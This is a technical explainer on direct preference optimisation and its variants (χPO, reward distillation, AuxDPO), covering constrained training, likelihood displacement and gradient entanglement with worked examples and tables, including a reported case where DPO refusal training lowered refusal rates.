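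How much data a method needs depends on how well the data covers certain policies, and Huang and colleagues group methods by which policies those are. The better methods need good coverage only of the policy one hopes to match, while the worse ones need it for every policy the model could represent, since any badly covered policy might look good by accident. Citing analyses by Zhu and colleagues (2023) and Song and colleagues (2024), they place DPO in the worse group. Zhu's result, which is for a simple linear class of policies, puts PPO there too. Sampling from the policy, as PPO does, thus removes the blind spot about C but doesn't add any human labels.

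### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from responses whose rewards are uncertain. Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO. It replaces μ(u) = log u with

μ(u) = u + log u

and clips the resulting reward difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true reward. The new μ comes from penalising the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared part does the work. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, as the f-DPO derivation requires. Any positive weight on the KL part gives the same guarantee.

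The two penalties differ most on rare responses. Suppose the reference produces a response once in a million times, the learned reward for it is mistakenly 1 higher than for any other response, and λ = 0.05. Under KL alone, the best policy multiplies the response's relative weight by e^20 and gives it 99.8% of the probability. Under the combined penalty, the multiplier is about 18, so the response's probability rises only to roughly two in 100,000. In general, the ratio to the reference can grow like exp(R/λ) under KL but only like 1 + R/λ under the combined penalty.

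The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. If λ suits that π′, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy's expected reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C(π′) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and V limits how far apart the rewards implied by any of those policies can be. The only coverage in the bound is that of π′. Since the reference has a coverage of 1, the trained policy also can't be much worse than the reference once n is large.

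The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference, a model class that contains the ideal policy, and exact minimisation. It does not require repeated labels, because with enough data the same responses, or ones the model class ties together, appear in many comparisons. In the three-response example, where R is log 6, getting within 0.1 of the reward of always answering A would take about 4 million pairs, multiplied by the logarithm and by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how the error depends on coverage, but not for choosing the size of a dataset. The best λ also depends on quantities that Huang and colleagues say they don't know how to estimate from data.

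With a single label, the new μ changes little. At λ = 0.1 the χPO loss is 0.55 for the policy (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and 0.41 for the policy that nearly always answers C, so χPO ranks the two as DPO does. The protection comes from many comparisons that together reach C. Apart from the clipping, χPO is also a ratio-based loss with an increasing μ, so it can't reach π* or preserve good behaviour in the sense of the earlier theorems. It is designed to achieve a high expected reward, so it is a candidate for developers who want π^δ without trusting rewards that the data barely support.

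### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues put a separate reward model back into the process. They train it on the preference pairs, score responses with it once, in advance, and then fit the policy to the scores with

( r(y1,x) − r(y2,x) − λ log u_1 + λ log u_2 )²

where u_1 and u_2 are the ratios to the reference. A real-valued score difference is always finite, so the policy no longer has an infinite gap to chase. The pairs for this second step need no labels, so they can include C. If the pairs cover every response, the minimiser is exactly the RLHF optimum for that reward. It therefore brings back the full effect of λ, together with RLHF's failure to preserve good behaviour.

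This step moves the problem to the reward model, whose training loss also has no finite minimum when each pair has only one label. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF works despite this because reward models underfit in practice, which gives the policy a finite target. Distillation benefits in the same way, and a developer can also regularise the reward model and test it on held-out pairs before using it to train a policy.

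Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version of DPO, which adds γ · KL(π_ref‖π) to the loss. This divergence is an average over the reference model's responses, and it becomes very large if the policy gives any of them almost no probability. In the example, any positive γ keeps C at exactly its reference probability of 20%, because A and B enter the DPO term only through their ratio. At γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20. But at γ = 0.01, the largest value in their experiments, A is about 60 trillion times as probable as B.

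Huang and colleagues dispute how far this helps. They group pessimistic DPO with other methods that add a supervised term to DPO, and show that these methods can fail to achieve the better coverage guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The policies that a network of fixed size can represent do not form a convex set. The calculation for C gives such a simple result because it uses the set of all distributions, which is convex.

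Fisch and colleagues tested something narrower than the degenerate minimisers, which was how the methods perform as the length bias in the preference data varies. They relabelled pairs of Reddit post summaries with an "oracle" reward model, so that they knew the true reward. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle tends to favour longer summaries, so sets in which short ones usually win are misleading. Whenever the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO on the oracle's reward. An ensemble of five reward models, combined with the pessimistic term, generally did best on these sets. Pessimistic DPO without distillation showed no advantage over the distillation methods.

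The ensemble's members were trained on subsets with different length biases, so building it required already suspecting length. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training brought no gain. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no bias added, distillation from one reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% of wins each, and the ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. These policies were versions of PaLM 2 XS, a small model from 2023, so the gains may differ in size for current models. The results suggest that distillation is worth the extra work mainly when the labels contain a bias that someone can identify.

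### How close real training comes

Trained DPO models rarely look like the worst policies above. One reason is that networks share parameters across prompts as well as responses. Suppose four prompts ask for nearly the same thing, and raters choose the formal answer on three and the casual one on the fourth. For a network that treats the prompts alike, these labels amount to a 75% preference, which has a finite best gap. The infinite gap returns only if the network learns to tell the four prompts apart. Fisch and colleagues consider that realistic, since models have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer labelled pairs.

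The other reason is that training stops early. According to Hu and colleagues, this and similar constraints are why DPO models still reflect the reference, and reflect it more as λ increases. The stopping point then partly determines how close the model stays to the reference, a role the theory assigns to λ.

Neither reason keeps the gaps small on long responses. At λ = 0.1, the loss on a pair falls to 0.01 when the log-ratio gap reaches 46, which makes the odds 10^20 times what they were under the reference. In a 100-token rejected response, an average drop of 37% in each token's probability is enough to produce that gap.

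Labels in recent training data can be even more certain. For the OLMo 3 pairs described earlier, the rule is to always label the larger model's answer as preferred. Applying the rule again would give the same label every time, so more labels per pair would not bring the preference below 100%.

### Checks on the data and the policy

The number of labels per pair is the first thing to look up. If each pair has only one, a developer can have ten raters label a random sample of a few hundred pairs. When 99% of people prefer the same response, all ten raters will agree about 90% of the time; when 80% do, all ten will agree only about 11% of the time. The share of unanimous pairs is therefore a usable estimate of how many preferences are nearly certain. If that share is small, most pairs in the dataset show 100% agreement only because they have one label.

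When more labels are too expensive, a developer can still use the sample to improve the loss. If a random rater agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time, the developer can train DPO with a target preference of 90% instead of 100%. The best log-ratio gap is then log 9 divided by λ, or about 22 at λ = 0.1 and 0.2 at λ = 10. Like IPO, this makes the gap finite but identical for every pair, and it does nothing about C.

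The training loss does not show whether probability has moved to responses like C, so we have to sample from the trained policy to find out. For short answers from a fixed list, we can add up the probability of the answers that no rater compared and see how much higher it is than under the reference model. For open-ended text, almost every new sample is unlabelled, so this total is uninformative. A better measure is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), computed for the policy's own samples and for the preferred responses in the dataset. In the policy that nearly always answers C, this is +1.6 for C and −3.7 for A. When a policy's samples have gained much more than the preferred responses, someone should read the samples with the largest gains.

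## What early stopping, weight decay and limited capacity change

The general proof that DPO matches RLHF assumes that the policy can be any distribution for each prompt, which is not true in any training run. Hu and colleagues call anything that violates this assumption a constraint. Besides limited capacity and early stopping, their examples include weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the finite precision of computer arithmetic. Formally, a constraint restricts the policy to a set S. If a developer makes one pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, S contains every policy that training could reach in that number of updates.

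### Two losses with the same free optimum

According to Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper, the best policy in S under the DPO loss can differ from the best one under the RLHF loss, even when RLHF uses the true reward r*. The proof uses λ = 1 and a prompt with two responses that the reference model gives equally often.

The RLHF optimum is then π*, so the RLHF loss equals KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. In the DPO loss, the reference cancels and the two probabilities sum to 1, so the loss on a pair is −log π(y_w|x). Its average over raters is KL(π*‖π) plus a constant.

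Both divergences are zero only at π = π*, so an unrestricted policy has the same optimum under either loss. But they penalise different mistakes. KL(π‖π*) is large when the policy often gives responses that π* rarely gives, and KL(π*‖π) is large when the policy rarely gives responses that π* often gives. The proof includes this general difference but no example of a set S on which the two losses disagree.

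DPO and RLHF can produce different policies when the network's capacity is limited. Suppose π* gives the first response a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the network is too small to tell the prompts apart, so it must use one probability for both. DPO averages the two probabilities, which gives 0.70. RLHF averages their log-odds, log 9 and 0, which gives log 3, or a probability of 0.75. The difference grows when one preference is nearly unanimous. With 0.999 in place of 0.9, DPO gives 0.75 and RLHF gives 0.97.

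The two losses can disagree only when there is this kind of coupling between prompts, or between three or more responses. On a single prompt with two responses, the policy is just the probability of one response. As that probability increases, both losses fall until it reaches π* and rise afterwards. If π* is 0.9 and the constraint allows only values from 0.2 to 0.7, both losses are lowest at 0.7.

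### The weight-decay experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on the three-response example from the interpolation tests. They trained one policy with DPO and another with RLHF using the true reward, both at λ = 0.1 for 100 passes through the data. To imitate weight decay, they added the same penalty, α‖π‖², to both losses. The two policies were almost identical at α = 0, and the distance between them grew considerably as α increased.

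The experiment shows that a shared penalty can separate DPO from RLHF, but it does not isolate the effect in the theorem, because the same α is a stronger penalty relative to one loss than to the other. For example, a single prompt might have two responses, with λ = 1, a uniform reference and π* = 0.9. If the penalty applies to the probabilities, as the formula is written, RLHF settles at 0.76 and DPO at 0.72 when α = 1. No interval constraint could separate them here, and lowering DPO's α to about 0.74 also brings it to 0.76. Some of the reported distance may therefore come from unequal penalty strengths. The distance also can't grow indefinitely, because a very large α drives both policies to the uniform distribution.

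### The dilemma for DPO

When each pair has only one label, the unconstrained optimum of DPO's loss can ignore the reference model entirely, so developers have to stop training early or constrain it in some other way. But these constraints remove the guarantee that DPO finds the RLHF optimum. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO's good results in practice cannot be attributed without qualification to its derivation from RLHF, and that DPO should be judged by how its loss behaves under the constraints in use.

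Early stopping illustrates how far those results can be from the theory. Suppose a reference gives A and B equal probability, the only label favours A, and training adjusts the log-odds of A directly by plain gradient descent. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, A has a probability of 62% at λ = 0.1, 90% at λ = 1 and 67% at λ = 10. The free optimum is 100% in all three cases. At small λ the gradient is weak, so the policy has hardly moved, and at large λ the gradient fades as soon as A is slightly ahead. A developer who lowers λ from 1 to 0.1 to give preferences more weight would get a policy closer to the reference. (Adam largely removes the effect at small λ.)

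The same group has described the problem in stronger and weaker terms. The workshop abstract *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization* claims that the DPO reparameterisation "no longer holds" under constraints. Kong and colleagues write in 2025 only that constraints may obscure the reparameterisation's role and DPO's equivalence with RLHF.

Every policy is the exact RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, λ log(π/π_ref), and this remains true under any constraint that allows the policy. But a constraint can prevent the implicit reward from matching the true reward, r*. DPO picks the allowed policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may not be the allowed policy that does best on r*.

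### DPO as a penalty and as a Gaussian model

If the RLHF derivation no longer fully justifies the loss, another reading of DPO might. Hu and colleagues give two, which Kong and colleagues develop as first steps toward an analysis that still holds under constraints.

The first rewrites the loss on a pair, up to a constant, as

log(γ + u), with γ = ( π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) )^λ and u = ( π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) )^λ

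Training changes only u. The function is concave, rising steeply near u = 0 and flattening further out. Statisticians use penalties of this shape in robust estimation so that a few large values add little to the total. Kong and colleagues point to compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements by assuming that most of its components are zero.

The reference affects the penalty through γ, which sets the curvature. The penalty is almost a count of the pairs with nonzero u when γ is near zero, and almost a straight line when γ is very large. Hu and colleagues treat γ as a measure of noise, since a large value means the reference favours the rejected response. Earlier researchers who studied such penalties recommended a straighter shape when noise is high, to avoid poor local minima, and a more curved one when noise is low. DPO makes this adjustment automatically for each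 pair.

Whether the adjustment helps depends on whether the reference or the rater is right. If λ = 0.1 and the policy currently gives both responses in a pair equal probability, a reference margin of −10 makes γ 2.7 and the pair's weight in the gradient 0.27λ. A margin of +10 makes γ 0.37 and the weight 0.73λ. DPO therefore gives less weight to pairs where the label contradicts the reference. This protects against mistaken labels, but it is also the premature satisfaction that HyPO tries to remove.

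The second reading derives DPO from a Gaussian model. For each pair, take the two numbers

( π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) )^(λ/2) and ( π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) )^(λ/2)

and pretend that both are draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same unknown variance s. Their squares are u and γ. The negative log-likelihood is (u + γ)/(2s) + log s plus a constant, and it is lowest at s = (u + γ)/2. Inserting that value leaves log(u + γ) plus a constant, which is the DPO loss again. The shared variance is what brings in the reference. If the reference strongly favours the rejected response, the estimated variance is large, and a large ratio under the policy costs less.

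The assumptions of this model are unrealistic. Both numbers are always positive, so they can't come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and Hu and colleagues chose the power λ/2 so that the derivation would yield the DPO loss. They use the derivation to show that the same loss can follow from quite unrelated premises, so the premises are a poor guide to how the loss behaves. We can't tell from either reading where a constrained policy will end up.

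### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, characterise the constrained policy. The implicit rewards of the policies a network can represent form a surface within the space of possible rewards. A network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so the true reward usually lies off this surface, which makes the model misspecified in the statistical sense.

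With unlimited labels, DPO selects the point on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. It measures closeness by the KL divergence for each pair of responses, weighted by how often the pair appears in the dataset. If the true reward lies on the surface, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the data collector's choice of which responses to compare affects the policy.

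Their example has one prompt, three responses D, E and F with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a reference model that gives each response equal probability. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising D's probability always lowers E's. Suppose nearly all the labelled pairs compare D with F. People prefer D in 73% of these comparisons, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of E, the best response. The table gives the exact results at λ = 1.

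| Policy | D (reward 1) | E (reward 2) | F (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs D and F | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the lopsided dataset, DPO reverses the preference between D and E and ends with a lower expected reward than the reference. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end with a lower expected reward than the reference. The reference is an allowed policy with no KL penalty, so its score equals its expected reward, and the best allowed policy must score at least as high.

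More labels, better optimisation and better coverage would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data, exact minimisation and a reference model that gives each of the three responses a third of the probability. But a single parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction, and we can't use the example to estimate how far a large network would deviate.

### The AuxDPO repair

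Gopalan and colleagues base their fix on a property of RLHF. When λ is large, the best allowed policy is one small step from the reference, and many different rewards produce the same step. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of D and E, and any amount to the reward of F, doesn't change the step.

AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset an adjustable offset, which the loss adds to the response's implicit reward. A penalty keeps the offsets close to combinations that would not change the RLHF step. In the example, the offsets can account for the preference between D and F, so θ no longer has to. The comparisons of D with E then determine θ, even if they are rare, as long as there are enough to measure the preference. At λ = 1, E's probability rises to 51% and the expected reward to 1.20.

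That is still well below RLHF's 1.42, because the guarantee applies only when λ is large. At λ = 10, far above the usual settings, θ is nearly the same under both methods (−0.050 for AuxDPO and −0.053 for RLHF).

A second difficulty is that real datasets contain far fewer responses than the model has parameters. The theory assigns an offset to every possible response, and because these far outnumber the parameters, many combinations of offsets leave the RLHF step unchanged. The actual loss has offsets only for the responses in the dataset. Unless the gradients for those responses happen to be linearly dependent, the only combination that leaves that step exactly unchanged is all zeros, which is ordinary DPO. AuxDPO's effect must then come from the penalty being soft, a case the theory doesn't describe.

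AuxDPO's reported gains are nonetheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. Accuracy was 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, with the correct answer as the preferred response, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. They did not train a model with RLHF, so the results do not show whether AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF policy, as it was designed to.

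### When the reward model is limited too

Theorem 3 and the projection argument both compare DPO with an RLHF run that knows the true reward, but real reward models also have limits. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows either the policy or the reward model to be too limited. It scores each final policy by its true expected reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the reference.

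The two-prompt example covers the four combinations. Each entry is the probability of the first response. Under π*, this probability is 0.90 on one prompt and 0.50 on the other.

| | Reward model can tell the prompts apart | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can tell them apart | Both methods: 0.90 and 0.50 | DPO: 0.90 and 0.50; RLHF: 0.70 on both |
| Policy cannot | DPO: 0.70 on both; RLHF: 0.75 on both | Both methods: 0.70 on both |

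RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is limited. If the policy and reward model are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods tie. If their limits differ, either method can do better. In this example, RLHF falls much further behind DPO with a weak reward model than DPO falls behind RLHF with a weak policy. The gap in average score is 0.118 in the first case (top right cell) and 0.006 in the second (bottom left cell).

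Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects labels on new pairs of responses drawn from the current policy. When only the policy is limited, online DPO cannot always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. When both models share the same limits, however, it can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO because it concentrates the comparisons on responses the policy currently gives.

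Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder task than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time and must account for the rewards of all the continuations that the reference might produce. They cite OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, which paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. By this argument, a policy is more likely in practice to be too limited than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF.

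The difference in difficulty also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n labelled pairs, a reward model's error shrinks like k·log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO loses the advantage of sparsity because the policy's target mixes the reward with the reference model's continuations.

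That faster rate requires an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical when d is large. For an efficient estimator, they prove only a weaker error bound of about √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n reaches roughly d², or a million pairs in this example. With that many pairs, the efficient estimator's error bound is about 0.019, compared with 0.001 for d/n. The proof therefore shows that reward learning has an advantage in principle, but not with a method that is practical at scale.

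Their small-scale experiments agree with the theory. They used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on safety preferences and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. In separate runs with 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

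Shi and colleagues offer the same explanation for conflicting results in other studies. They suggest that DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original tests because the reward model, built on GPT-2-large, was weak. In a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, RLHF beat DPO when it had a good reward model. These are interpretations after the fact, since neither study varied model capacity to test the theory. Still, they are a reason to check a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs before choosing between the methods. If it is no more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, RLHF's extra stage adds little.

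### Losses without an RLHF derivation

Hu and colleagues argue that their own loss, an early version of EXPO, avoids the problem. It has separate terms for the preference target and the reference target, and they don't claim that it is equivalent to RLHF, so they don't rely on an equivalence that constraints could break.

This is true of the justification but not of the results, because the proofs that the loss reaches π* at one end of the range of λ and preserves good behaviour also assume a policy that can be any distribution. Suppose again that the network must give the first response the same probability on two prompts. The reference gives it 0.9 on both, which matches π* on one prompt, but π* is 0.5 on the other. The early EXPO loss is minimised at 0.80 when λ = 1, and the minimum moves to 0.70 as λ goes to zero. Either value makes behaviour worse on the prompt the reference had right,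 and neither matches π* on either prompt.

The loss still does better than DPO here. At λ = 1, DPO gives 0.95, which is further from the bad prompt's target than the reference was. Separate targets can therefore help under a constraint, although the theorems do not guarantee it.

The case against DPO has the same limitation, because the proofs that ratio-based losses cannot reach π* or preserve good behaviour are also about free minimisers. A DPO run that stops early may get closer to π* than the minimiser is. To compare losses under realistic conditions, a developer can repeat the three-response tests with parameters shared between prompts, and with the optimiser, number of steps and weight decay planned for the real run.

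## Following the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses

A DPO run can lower its loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. With one label per pair, the DPO loss has optima that give the preferred response almost no probability, but this doesn't explain why ordinary training, which starts at the reference and stops early, would move toward them.

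### The gradient and its asymmetry

The DPO loss pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with the same weight, λs, where s is σ(λ log u_l − λ log u_w). A small change in log π is the change in π divided by π, so the slopes of the loss in the probabilities themselves are

∂L/∂π(y_w|x) = −λs / π(y_w|x) and ∂L/∂π(y_l|x) = λs / π(y_l|x)

The downward push on the rejected response is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large as the upward push on the preferred one. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.01, this factor is 10. It grows as training widens the gap between them.

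Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, concluded from a version of this asymmetry that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses faster than to give good ones. They took the slopes of the loss in the ratios u_w and u_l, and the slope in u_l is steeper by a factor of u_w/u_l. That factor is 1 for every pair at the start of training and exceeds 1 once the pair's loss drops below log 2. The paper has no experiments.

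The asymmetry can't explain displacement by itself, because training changes response probabilities only through the network's parameters. A change in the parameters alters π(y_l|x) by π(y_l|x) times the change in its logarithm, which cancels the large factor 1/π(y_l|x). *3D-Properties* also notes that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability becomes extremely large as that probability approaches zero, but the gradients for individual tokens stay on the same scale for both responses.

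If each response has its own softmax parameter, one DPO step raises the preferred response's parameter by a small ε and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by ε(1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), which is always positive. Training on a single pair can therefore lower the probability of its preferred response only if the responses share parameters.

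### Gradient entanglement

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the network's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. For a small step, and leaving out its size, the changes are

change in log π(y_w|x) = |g_w|² − g_w·g_l

change in log π(y_l|x) = g_w·g_l − |g_l|²

The inner product g_w·g_l is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. The gap grows by |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative, so the step lowers the loss. But the preferred response becomes less probable whenever g_w·g_l exceeds |g_w|². For example, if |g_w|² = 1, |g_l|² = 4 and g_w·g_l = 1.6, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 0.6 and that of the rejected response falls by 2.4. If g_w·g_l exceeds |g_l|², both responses become more probable, which is a problem when the rejected one is unsafe.

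*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues with identifying this coupling, known as gradient entanglement. IPO has it too, because its different loss curve changes the size of the step on a pair but not its direction.

Words shared by the two responses can produce such gradients. A token's log-probability changes with its own score at a rate of 1 minus its probability, so less probable tokens get a stronger push. Suppose raters prefer "a good film" to "a bad film", and the model gives "film" a probability of 60% after "a good" and 30% after "a bad". The preferred response pushes the score of "film" up by 0.4, and the rejected one pushes it down by 0.7. If the network treats the two contexts alike, the net push is −0.3 in both, and "film" becomes less probable in the preferred response as well. The shared opening word "a" has no effect because its two gradients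 cancel. *InfoPO* (2025) also attributes the effect to shared tokens, although its explanation relies partly on the factor 1/π(y_l|x), which cancels.

### When the two responses are similar

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't need long responses or conflicting pairs. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and each response was a single token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt per run. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

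| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Among the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" with a leading space |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The shifts in the first and fourth rows are harmless, because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. In the other three rows, the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing, and the probability of the opposite answer rose. The same happened with IPO and with models that had no supervised stage.

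To explain this, Razin and colleagues look at how a network scores tokens. The network turns the prompt into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any token whose vector lies in that direction gets a higher score, whether or not it resembles the preferred token.

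The reversal is easy to see in one dimension. Put Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1 on a scale from denial to agreement. No minus Never is +1, so training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding toward agreement. Suppose No, Yes and Never start at 85%, 10% and 5%. Moving the embedding by +2 changes their probabilities to 13%, 86% and 0.1%. The odds of No over Never rise from 17 to 126, as the loss requires. Real training also changes the token vectors, which favours No, and involves far more dimensions.

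For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. The score is a simplification because it sets a group of coefficients to one, when in the models examined they were mostly positive. It also depends on response length. With H_w = (3, 1) and H_l = (1, 3) the score is −4, but doubling H_l to (2, 6) raises it to +2. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one.

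To test the score, they ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs chosen at five score levels. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of preferred responses, without exception for any model, and preferred responses in the lowest-scoring group gained probability. Edit distance, which earlier researchers had suggested as the warning sign, did not predict the falls; two texts can share few words and still have nearly the same representations in the network.

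### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied how lowering the probability of a rejected response affects the model's other possible outputs. When gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of these other tokens gains the most, and the rest may lose probability once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

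Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and training pushes down the last one. Per unit of step size, their log-probabilities change by about +0.23, −0.33, −0.38 and −1.43, so only the most likely token gains. If training had pushed down the 15% token instead, the log-probability of the 10% token would have fallen by about 0.28 rather than 0.38. The damage to other tokens is therefore greater when the rejected token is improbable.

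In a full DPO step, the push on the preferred response cancels this redistribution wherever both responses have the same preceding text, so the squeeze can appear only after the responses diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in practice than in their simple case.

They tested it on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, tracking the probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, the preferred response, the rejected response and paraphrases of both all became less probable. To find where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token at each position along the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The model predicted each token from the preceding words of the preferred response, so the rise shows that it became more certain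 at each step, but not that it would write any particular text. They suggest that this certainty could explain why some models start repeating phrases.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same decline in the preferred response's probability on code correctness and code efficiency tasks, even when supervised fine-tuning came first. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, traces the squeeze to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the updates that lower the rejected response's probability can still be large and noisy. OLMo 3's pairs may include many easy negatives, because their rejected responses come from a much smaller model.

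### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They treated refusals as preferred, and if both responses had the same label, they used a general reward model to choose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

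On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness does not explain the drop in refusals.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability moved to compliant responses. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals. When the training data instead had responses from a varied set of models and labels from human raters, the preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall.

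The experiment also shows a limit to the common advice to train on pairs sampled from the current model. Ren and Sutherland's theory favours such pairs because their rejected responses are less improbable and so cause less squeezing. But the experiment's pairs were sampled this way, which made it likely that both responses would be refusals.

### Changing the loss

Several fixes change the loss so that training raises the preferred response's probability more strongly or lowers the rejected response's probability less strongly. The table gives the loss on a pair for five of them, where α, κ, k, m, c and t are the extra settings.

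| Repair | Loss on a pair |
|---|---|
| Added supervised term | DPO loss − α log π(y_w\|x) |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ( λ log u_w − λ log u_l − κλ max(0, −log u_w) ) |
| Down-weighted rejected term | −log σ( λ log u_w − kλ log u_l ), with k below 1 |
| Bounded-DPO | −log σ( λ log u_w − λ log(1 − m + m·u_l) ), with m between 0 and 1 |
| Calibrated log-ratios | DPO loss + c(λ log u_w − t)² + c(λ log u_l + t)² |

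The tradeoff is clearest with down-weighting. The next table shows the effect of one small step in the earlier example, where |g_w|² = 1, |g_l|² = 4 and g_w·g_l = 1.6.

| k | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 0.625 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.25 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

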